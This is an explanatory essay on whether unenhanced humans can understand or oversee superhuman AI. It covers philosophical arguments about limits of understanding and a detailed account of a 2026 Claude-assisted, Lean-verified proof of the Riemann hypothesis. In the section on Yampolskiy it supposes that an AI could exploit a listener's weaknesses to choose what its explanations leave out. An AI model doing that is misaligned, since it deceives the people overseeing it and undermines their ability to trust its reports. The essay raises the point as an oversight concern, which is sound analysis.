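# Can humans understand far-future or AI-driven worlds without cognitive enhancement?

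## What it means to understand a world shaped by greater intelligence

Philosophers have long asked whether parts of reality are beyond human understanding, and research on artificial intelligence has made the question practical. People may soon share the world with superhuman AI systems, which outperform the best humans at a given task. Their descendants may live in societies as strange to anyone alive now as an airport would be to a medieval farmer. If unaided human brains cannot make sense of such worlds, it is unclear how humans could supervise the machines that run them or plan sensibly for the people who will live in them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system.

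The word "understand" covers several abilities here, and a person can have one of them without the others.

### A refused loan

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes a hypothetical lender that uses a neural network to approve or reject applicants based on a hundred facts about each one. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Suppose the network rejects a woman who has never missed a payment. An auditor could confirm that the network received the right figures and that applicants with scores like hers default as often as the bank claims. This is verification, which means establishing that a claim is true or that an action does what it should, with or without knowing why.

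The auditor might finish that job with no idea why those hundred facts add up to a refusal. Understanding means knowing the reason well enough to explain it to the woman and to predict what the network would decide about her brother. Neither the check nor the explanation settles whether a bank ought to lend this way, for instance whether a neighbourhood's past defaults should count against somebody who moved there last month. That question calls for evaluation, which means judging whether an outcome is good or wanted.

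The woman may be able to evaluate the refusal well, because she knows what losing the house would do to her family, even though she cannot check the statistics. A retired loan officer may understand an old scoring rule completely and still be wrong about whether it predicts anything. So even if humans cannot understand some machine, they may still be able to check its work, though checking it perfectly would not settle whether they should want the result.

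### Help inside the head and outside it

Cognitive enhancement is a change to a person's own mental capacity, which could come from drugs, gene edits, brain implants or, at the extreme, emulation of the brain in a computer. Writing, computers, institutions and AI assistants are external aids, which leave the brain unchanged. Whether "unenhanced" humans can keep up depends on where the line between enhancement and external aids is drawn, and a well-known argument holds that it should not be drawn at the skull.

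*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, starts with a player who must decide whether a shape on a screen fits a slot, as in Tetris. The player can rotate the shape in imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future version, use a brain implant that does the same job as the button. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work and differs only in its location, and whether location matters is the point in dispute. The button is also faster. Tetris players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but roughly 300 to choose and press the button, and they often press it to find out whether a shape fits.

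In their second example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere, and goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. On their account, the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he constantly relies on it, can easily consult it and automatically accepts what he finds there. They add, less firmly, that he once consciously endorsed each entry. Popple, however, argues in *The Write Kind of Memory* that human remembering works in a way the notebook does not capture, so even if minds do extend, the example is not sufficient evidence for it.

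When overseeing AI, it still seems sensible to treat the mind as ending at the skull, whoever is right about Otto. An overseer who accepted an AI assistant's reports as automatically as Otto accepts his notebook would meet that condition of the theory and, by this theory, have a bigger mind, but would also have stopped checking the assistant. Otto at least wrote the entries himself, whereas nobody has endorsed in advance what an AI assistant is about to report. Treating the assistant as an external aid keeps in view the question of whether to trust it.

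### The case for permanent limits

The standard term for a permanent limit on understanding, cognitive closure, comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or theory. More time would not help such a mind, because it cannot form the concept it needs. Closure is relative to the type of mind. A monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and humans have the concept of an electron, which monkeys presumably lack. A property is no less real or natural because some minds are closed to it.

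A mind that cannot grasp an explanation may still notice that one is needed. McGinn describes a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so it could not understand any physics that uses them to explain visible things. Yet it might notice that something needed explaining and stay permanently puzzled. McGinn thinks humans are in this position about how brains produce consciousness, though he admits that a long record of failure only suggests this. A similar worry about machines is that a model's computation may rely on alien concepts, which humans could not come to understand.

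In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky calls it a truism that human understanding has limits, for anyone who accepts that humans are organisms. The genetic endowment that lets a body grow arms also prevents it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different. He gives the example of rats, which can learn complicated mazes but can't be trained to run a prime number maze. *Cognitive Capacity* describes this as a maze in which the animal must turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh branches, and so on up the primes. Chomsky suggests that a differently built intelligence might find human mysteries simple and wonder why humans keep missing the answer.

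The rat in the prime-number maze is weaker evidence of human limits than it first appears, because the rat works alone. It cannot ask another rat, keep a record of its last hundred runs or inherit a number system from earlier generations. A person who had never met the idea of a prime number might well fail too. People succeed by using a concept that somebody else worked out and passed on in words and symbols. Chomsky partly concedes this when he remarks that humans, who cannot navigate as ants and bees do, can sometimes match them with instruments. The analogy does show that an evolved brain can permanently lack a concept. We can infer much less from it about a species that stores its thinking outside its brains, although such a species could also have blind spots that none of its members would notice.

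Yampolskiy's argument rests on the size of explanations, not on concepts humans lack. He argues that some decisions by advanced AI are unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. He calls the matching limit on the human side incomprehensibility, meaning that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. In the loan case, the bank could print all hundred features with the network's weights, which would be accurate but useless. Or it could name the two most important features. The woman could follow that explanation, but it would misrepresent the decision, since the other 98 features also counted and the two alone might have produced a different answer.

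He backs this with a counting argument from the theory of data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings (counting the empty one). No method can therefore shorten every string without losing information, because at least two would share the same short version. If a string encodes a decision along with the model and data behind it, then some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the string that encodes them. Human short-term memory adds a further limit. It holds about seven items, and Yampolskiy compares it with a machine that could hold a trillion.

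The counting argument is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yampolskiy draws. It proves that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that the decisions people care about are among them. A decision that depends on some regularity in the world should compress better than random digits. Full accuracy is also a severe standard, which people fail when they explain their own decisions. Yampolskiy notes that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face. Elsewhere in the paper, he imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation leaves out nearly everything the program computed, yet a decent player could understand it and use the idea in another game.

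I think a problem of trust remains. Any short explanation leaves something out, and the person who receives it often cannot tell whether the omission mattered. An AI with information about its listener's weaknesses could use it to choose what to leave out.

### The case against

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, denies that any part of reality is closed to human understanding. In the central passage of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality may exceed the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory exceeds a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if "capacity" means speed and memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it means something that no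 automation could supply, then in his view Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch concludes that humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained.

The second half of this argument assumes the point at issue. "No human can explain it" amounts to "it has no explanation" only if humans are already universal explainers. McGinn's closed properties have ordinary natural explanations that some type of mind cannot form. Chomsky similarly objects that an unending search for better explanations may still leave things out, just as the infinitely many sentences of English include none in Greek.

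Deutsch gives an independent argument in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that brains are Turing-complete, so they can run any program that any computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory. All hardware differences between a human and a greater mind therefore come down to speed and memory, and technology can add to both.

But a person can run a program without understanding it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines using an infinite notebook and infinite time to work out an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The commenter could probably follow every step and still be unable to say anything about the result. Another commenter points out that a kindergarten child could carry out Boolean operations without knowing what they were for.

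Time also limits what people can understand. Universality implies that humans could understand an explanation that takes four hundred years to read, but it would be no use to someone who must decide this afternoon whether to approve or stop a machine. Patel makes a similar point by citing a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that these adults could explain quantum computing if they wanted to and acquired the culture that goes with it. That may be true, but we can infer little from it about what anyone will manage in practice.

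Deutsch says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast. But this is cognitive enhancement, so it doesn't help people who go without it. Deutsch and Yampolskiy disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Yampolskiy allows that humans given infinite time might belong to the same theoretical class of machine as a superintelligence, and insists only that in practice they do not.

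The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis make a more careful case for optimism in *The end of science?* (2020). They argue that pessimists confuse being unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can count the edges and faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, though probably none of them can picture one. Quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments very accurately, yet Richard Feynman, one of its leading experts, said that nobody understood it.

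Feynman was using "understand" in a stricter sense than the loan example does. Physicists can explain quantum effects and apply the theory to new problems, which is enough understanding for most purposes, even if they can never picture what is happening. Gravity is a similar case. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and Chomsky argues that physicists never removed the absurdity but settled for understanding their theories instead of the world.

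Boudry and colleagues also object to judging the species by one unaided brain. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Metaphors also help, and can build on one another. Physicists once pictured the atom as a small solar system, and the solar system had itself seemed bizarre until people got used to it. Since nobody can list all the aids that may yet exist, pessimists must show that no combination of them would ever help. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to make each step harder than the last, and doubt that anyone will reach a point where progress suddenly stops.

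In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans, having evolved among slow, middle-sized objects, will never grasp curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that a limit is permanent, but it offers much less reassurance about AI. Proving the aliens wrong took 40,000 years, and a regulator with a deadline can't wait even centuries to understand something. People also built the theory of curved space-time themselves, at a pace they set.

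### When models fail

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the best-known claim about what happens once humans no longer determine how fast the world changes. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) calls this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that outdo humans by a similar margin would change the world faster than humans could revise their understanding of it.

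He had met the problem as a writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an online article on the idea, quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words ["Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."]

Vinge describes a "weakly superhuman" mind as a human-like mind that runs very fast, and a strongly superhuman one as different in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of doggy living, would arrive at any human insight. Deutsch's position amounts to saying that humans, unlike dogs, have already crossed the only threshold of this kind, so any smarter mind would be only weakly superhuman. Nobody has settled which of them is right. Vinge still thinks we can say something about the future, and he discusses human extinction and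 other ways it might go badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that our ignorance about a smarter mind is only partial. *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So when its programmers made it a stronger player than themselves, they lost the ability to predict its every move, but they still knew that it would try to win.

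Suppose an observer watching Deep Blue play chess sees twenty legal moves and, having no better idea, gives each a 5% chance. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same odds. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both machines' next moves but expects very different outcomes. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests an advantage the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. As the stronger player improves, the observer can predict its victory more confidently, even though its moves become harder to predict.

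We can predict that a strong chess program will win without predicting its moves, because we know its goal and the game limits what it can do. A novice cannot imagine everything the program might play but knows, as Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability*, that it will not reach out and upset the board. We have no such assurance about an AI that acts in the wider world, and if we don't know its goal, we can be confident that it will succeed and still know little about what success would look like. Even then, we can infer some things. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

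### Four questions for each case

General arguments about minds go no further than this, so the next step is to examine particular cases. Four questions help compare these cases, and the example of the refused loan shows how to use the questions.

The auditor had to understand whether the bank's default figures were right, and the woman had to understand why the network refused her. The obstacle here was a hundred interacting features, though in other cases it may be a missing concept, a lack of time, or information that somebody kept back. External aids, in this case statistical records and an outside auditor, were enough to verify the figures without any change to anyone's brain. The woman still had no explanation that was both short and faithful to the decision, and the auditor's report could not settle whether the bank ought to lend this way.

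## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before anyone understood it

The auditor of the refused loan could confirm the bank's figures without knowing why the network had turned anyone down. In November 2026 mathematicians were in much the same position with the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject. A day after a proof appeared, they knew it was correct, but nobody, including the man who released it, could explain all of it.

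### Counting primes

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes get rarer as numbers get larger, falling from 25% of the first 100 numbers to about 7.8% of the first million. No simple rule gives the next prime, but Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that Gauss's method predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis is about how large the error in such estimates can get as the numbers grow.

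Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 while studying the zeta function. The function's value at a number s is the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on for ever. For s = 2, the total is π²/6, about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had already found that multiplying one factor for each prime, 1/(1 − 2^−s) × 1/(1 − 3^−s) × 1/(1 − 5^−s) and so on, gives the same total. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Facts about the zeta function are therefore also facts about primes.

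Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. He then asked which inputs make the function equal zero. The inputs −2, −4, −6 and so on do, for reasons that have little to do with primes. He hypothesized that all the remaining zeros have a real part of exactly ½, and so lie on one vertical line.

Each of those zeros adds a ripple to the error in the prime count, and the further right the zero lies, the faster its ripple grows. If all the zeros are on the line, the error for primes below x stays near the square root of x, apart from slowly growing factors. A single zero with real part 0.8 would let the error grow like x^0.8. When x is a trillion, its square root is a million and x^0.8 is about four billion. A generalised version of the hypothesis extends the claim to related functions, which track the primes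 in regular patterns, such as those ending in 7. Mathematicians had proved many other theorems by assuming it was true.

### From announcement to certificate

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, began concentrated work on the problem with Claude, the company's model, on 6 October 2026. The main breakthrough came late on 15 November, and the generalised version followed the next day. On 20 November he posted a four-page note on his website, with links to 14 compressed archives of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so exactly that a program can check every step. The code ran to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

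Alpöge was open about how much of the proof he had not absorbed. He wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas, but that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The last part relied on a branch of number theory in which he had little mastery, and where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense". He wrote that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

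A smaller result that summer had followed a more usual order. Claude found something new about the zeros of the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Anthropic had Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman study it to see what was new.

On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative jointly certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, and said they had full confidence in the result. Lean FRO is a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative supports Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. Dozens of people had by then run the code themselves. TheZvi recalls in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed five weeks earlier that a proof might come in 2050.

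### What the checker establishes

Every term in a Lean statement has a definition, which rests on simpler definitions and finally on a few axioms. A proof is a long sequence of small steps, each of which applies a fixed rule to earlier results. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, Lean unfolds 2 as the number after the number after 0, then applies the definition of addition until both sides match. A small part of the program, called the kernel, does this checking. It rejects the whole proof if a single step fails, and it checks each step the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this kind of software "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

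A file can still pass the kernel without proving what its author says it proves. Lean lets people write "sorry" where a step is missing, so they can work on other parts first. An author could also add an extra axiom, or assume the hypothesis itself. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, and in the list for this proof, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found only the three axioms that Lean users accept as standard.

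The kernel might also have a bug, as Lean sometimes has. Programmers have therefore written separate kernels in several languages, since two are unlikely to share a mistake. One kernel, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third reached a limit on computing steps in five files, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and a further checker have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

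People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about. If somebody wrongly defined the zeta function as one that never equals zero, the hypothesis would be trivially true, and every kernel would accept a proof of it. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a New York Times report in which the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, on the first day, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent. He trusted Lean, but warned that one has to be careful that it is proving the intended thing.

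In this case the risk was small, because experts had already reviewed Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. Software confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this definition exactly. Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would have been hard if a definition were wrong. So people had to understand the hypothesis, as number theorists have since 1859, but they could establish that it was true without understanding the proof.

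Until recently, this help took much more time. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the Bonn mathematician Floris van Doorn says that translating one page of a textbook proof into code can take days or weeks, even when the library already has every concept it needs. In 2020, Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a proof that almost nobody else was qualified to judge, and confirmation took half a year. Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines in about six weeks. AI made the proof too long for people to check, but it also translated the proof into code that other software could check.

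### How the argument goes

Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, each repeated many times. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if its degree is 100 and each zero repeats ten times, there can be at most ten different solutions.

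Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new proof replaces the repetitions with a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in the chain takes the place of one more repetition. For a sum over the first X numbers, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as enough to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

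An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate gives an upper bound on a weighted count of primes, and the bound holds throughout certain very long stretches of the number line. Root.cz describes one of the central ideas behind the estimate as a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by a million must be either zero or at least a million in size, so proving that it is smaller than a million proves that it is zero.

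The ceiling rules out zeros to the right of Riemann's line, because the ripple from any such zero would eventually push the count above the ceiling. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

A mathematician can follow those last two steps in full and take the ceiling on trust. The atlas makes this easier because its compilers had the checker test the later steps separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. Mathematicians can therefore understand the proof one part at a time, while the checker guarantees that the parts nobody has read yet are correct.

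### Making it readable

Readers of the original code had almost no help, since only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Alpöge had mentioned in a footnote that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure as the length of the proof. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised. He explains in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* that he generated the longest text he could for fun because he did not want to attach a badly written machine draft to this problem. He said of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

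ITHome still used the false figure to calculate that a shorter version of the code would come to under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had a better basis for his estimate, since he was judging what mathematicians could achieve together. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he expects fewer than 10,000 pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000.

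Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by automatically removing everything the final theorem never used. This saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They did find that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including established theories that nobody had put into Lean before. In an ordinary paper, an author would simply cite much of this.

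Rewriting the proof worked far better than trimming it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff released two new versions, for which Claude wrote all the code. One has about 300,000 lines and is annotated for readers. The other has about 76,000 and is meant to be as short as possible. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the divisions between files had hidden, and condensed the result again. Some parts needed new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Independent checkers accepted the compact version, but no mathematician had read it through when it was released.

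Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. He set out the underlying argument in 15 steps. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long, and a central step still depends on 13 assumptions that the guide does not prove. Two much longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, try to cover everything. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. A team in Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to produce an article covering the whole proof, which srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* describes as the first of its kind.

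A kernel can confirm that 76,000 lines of code prove the same theorem as 17 million, so Claude could rewrite the code freely, but a kernel can't check these prose accounts. If a 1,687-page account misdescribes a step, the theorem is still true, but readers will misunderstand why, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice.

On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, released a six-page paper, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. It draws on the original code, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide, and aims to explain the central mechanism without the technical detail. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents it as the missing piece that makes the proof accessible. That is probably too generous, and the same article treats the 250,000 pages as fact. Six pages can show an expert the main idea, but they have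 to cite most of the supporting results instead of proving them. Still, it took only twelve days to get from millions of uncommented lines to a six-page account of the idea.

Understanding a method also means being able to use it elsewhere, and that work has begun. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and assumes exactly three outside results as axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems they are meant to represent. Extensions like this used to be good evidence that a person had understood a method, but they are weaker evidence now that an AI can do much of the work.

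The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution but requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, says in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that by 3 December the institute had moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of active problems.

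### Two easier cases

Another result from 2026 was short enough for people to check themselves, but it still needed explaining. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is invertible, meaning that the input can always be recovered from the output. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a map in three variables for which this is false.

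Anyone can do part of the check by hand. The third coordinate of the output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it equals −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) it is also 0. The other two coordinates also match at all three points. Three different inputs therefore have the same output, so the map has no inverse. A brief calculation confirms that the determinant is always −2.

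None of this explains why such a map should exist. Tao took up that question in a blog post of 21 July 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He counted 1,299 terms that all have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, while a typical polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He then showed that the map is a disguised form of a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic.

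A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from the linear factor, so three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But if the linear factor's root is distinct from the other two, a small change to the cubic moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which is which. This explains how a map can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall. Tao also had to show that, after restricting the multiplication to a suitable slice, the inputs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He could verify this coincidence by calculation, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

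The second comparison is closer to Riemann's problem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement says that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from where they would most disturb the distribution of primes, but not that they all lie on the line. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on it horribly written and said any journal would have rejected them at once. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that a few weeks later he had reduced the argument to half a page.

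Radziwiłł succeeded partly because the proof used many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that people had already toyed with them but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. An expert can compress a proof to half a page when other experts already know what each line refers to, but that half page would mean nothing to most people with a mathematics degree.

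### The dispute over its worth

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Radziwiłł objected to the result itself, telling Quanta Magazine that science asks why things are so and "this doesn't answer it at all". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats his remark.

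Conrad could compare Alpöge's proof with a rival one by his own former doctoral student, Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it without AI for almost twelve years and released his unfinished 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge. Conrad found the draft credible and without major gaps. Other experts preferred to wait because an earlier attempt of Masullo's had failed, and mathematicians could not say whether the new proof was right, even though he could presumably explain any page of it. They had known within a day that Alpöge's proof was right, despite his being unable to explain large parts of it.

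Tao has described what a proof like this lacks. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He said AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot manage the rest on their own. He used the word "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof when a person has found it. Someone who has worked on a problem for months knows which approaches fail, which steps matter, and which are routine. A machine's proof can pass every check without coming with any of this knowledge.

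Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly two thousand arrangements of regions and had a computer work through them, and many colleagues were unhappy. The mathematician William Thurston, in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, attributed this mainly to a desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, rather than to doubts about the theorem.

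Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that producing theorems is only part of this. He learned this from experience. As a young man, he proved so many results about foliations, a way of slicing up geometric spaces, that other researchers left the field. He had given them answers without the thinking behind them, and they assumed nothing was left to do. Number theorists could react to AI in the same way.

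Later work on the four-colour theorem settled any doubts about it. By the late 1990s another team had cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to confirm the whole argument. Both proofs still need a computer to go through hundreds of cases. But people understood Appel and Haken's strategy from the beginning, and only the long, repetitive casework was beyond them. With the Riemann hypothesis, the author himself was unsure of parts of the strategy when he published. Conrad's complaint is therefore stronger than any fair complaint against Appel and Haken.

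The main argument for releasing the code early is that it worked. Alpöge said that he intends to understand the argument, speak about it and write it up properly, and called what he had done so far just one step. If he had waited, he would have had to explain the argument alone, outside his own field. Instead, well over a hundred people were working on the code within days. They did a good deal of tidying up that he could have done himself, which is a fair complaint, but it is hard to believe that waiting would have brought understanding sooner.

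### How much was length and how much was ideas

Much of the original proof's difficulty came from its length and bad writing. Claude and Sernau's team removed more than 99% of the code and still proved the same results, and over nine-tenths of the original was tools that the final argument relied on. Claude shortened the proof before any mathematician had read all of it, which suggests that people no longer have to understand a proof for it to be shortened, contrary to Superinteressante's remark. The shorter version is easier to study, but its length doesn't show that anyone has done so.

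The proof's breadth is a harder obstacle to overcome. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. Another mathematician, Filippo Nuccio, thought it contained practically all the number theory of the last fifty years. Few people know all of that well, but number theorists know it collectively, much as the physicists who found the Higgs boson together covered what no one of them could alone. Maynard said in early December that no human yet fully understood the proof, but he expected that once people did, it could rank among the very best results in mathematics.

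The proof has so far shown no sign of an alien concept. Humans invented theta lifts, Galois representations and the other tools in the atlas, and there are textbooks about them. Alpöge was startled by the scale on which Claude used one of them, in a chain that gets longer as the numbers grow, but he could see at once why it was clever. Keating's first impression was that the ideas differed completely from those in the quasi-Riemann proof, so there may be more to learn than the outlines suggest. People have also read the hard estimate less than any other part. If it contains something people can't explain, that will probably show up among the assumptions still unproved in Rubinstein's guide.

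### Where there is no proof checker

After the announcement, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that progress in areas where results can be checked automatically does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports this alongside a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that cancer and heart disease will be things of the past within a decade. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than LeCun about what AI will soon do, makes a similar distinction. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes building better AI.

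Mathematicians could trust a proof they didn't understand because checking it was quick and easy, and a false proof was very unlikely to pass. Claude could try a bold simplification in the evening and know by morning whether it had worked. By contrast, testing whether a compound slows Alzheimer's disease takes years of trials on patients, the results are statistical, and a plausible but wrong explanation can go undetected for a long time. A kernel also ensures that a shortened proof still proves the theorem, whereas a doctor who reads an AI's one-page case for a treatment has to trust that the AI left out nothing important. Computer scientists have studied interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a stronger prover instead of reading the whole proof, but these too need an exactly stated claim.

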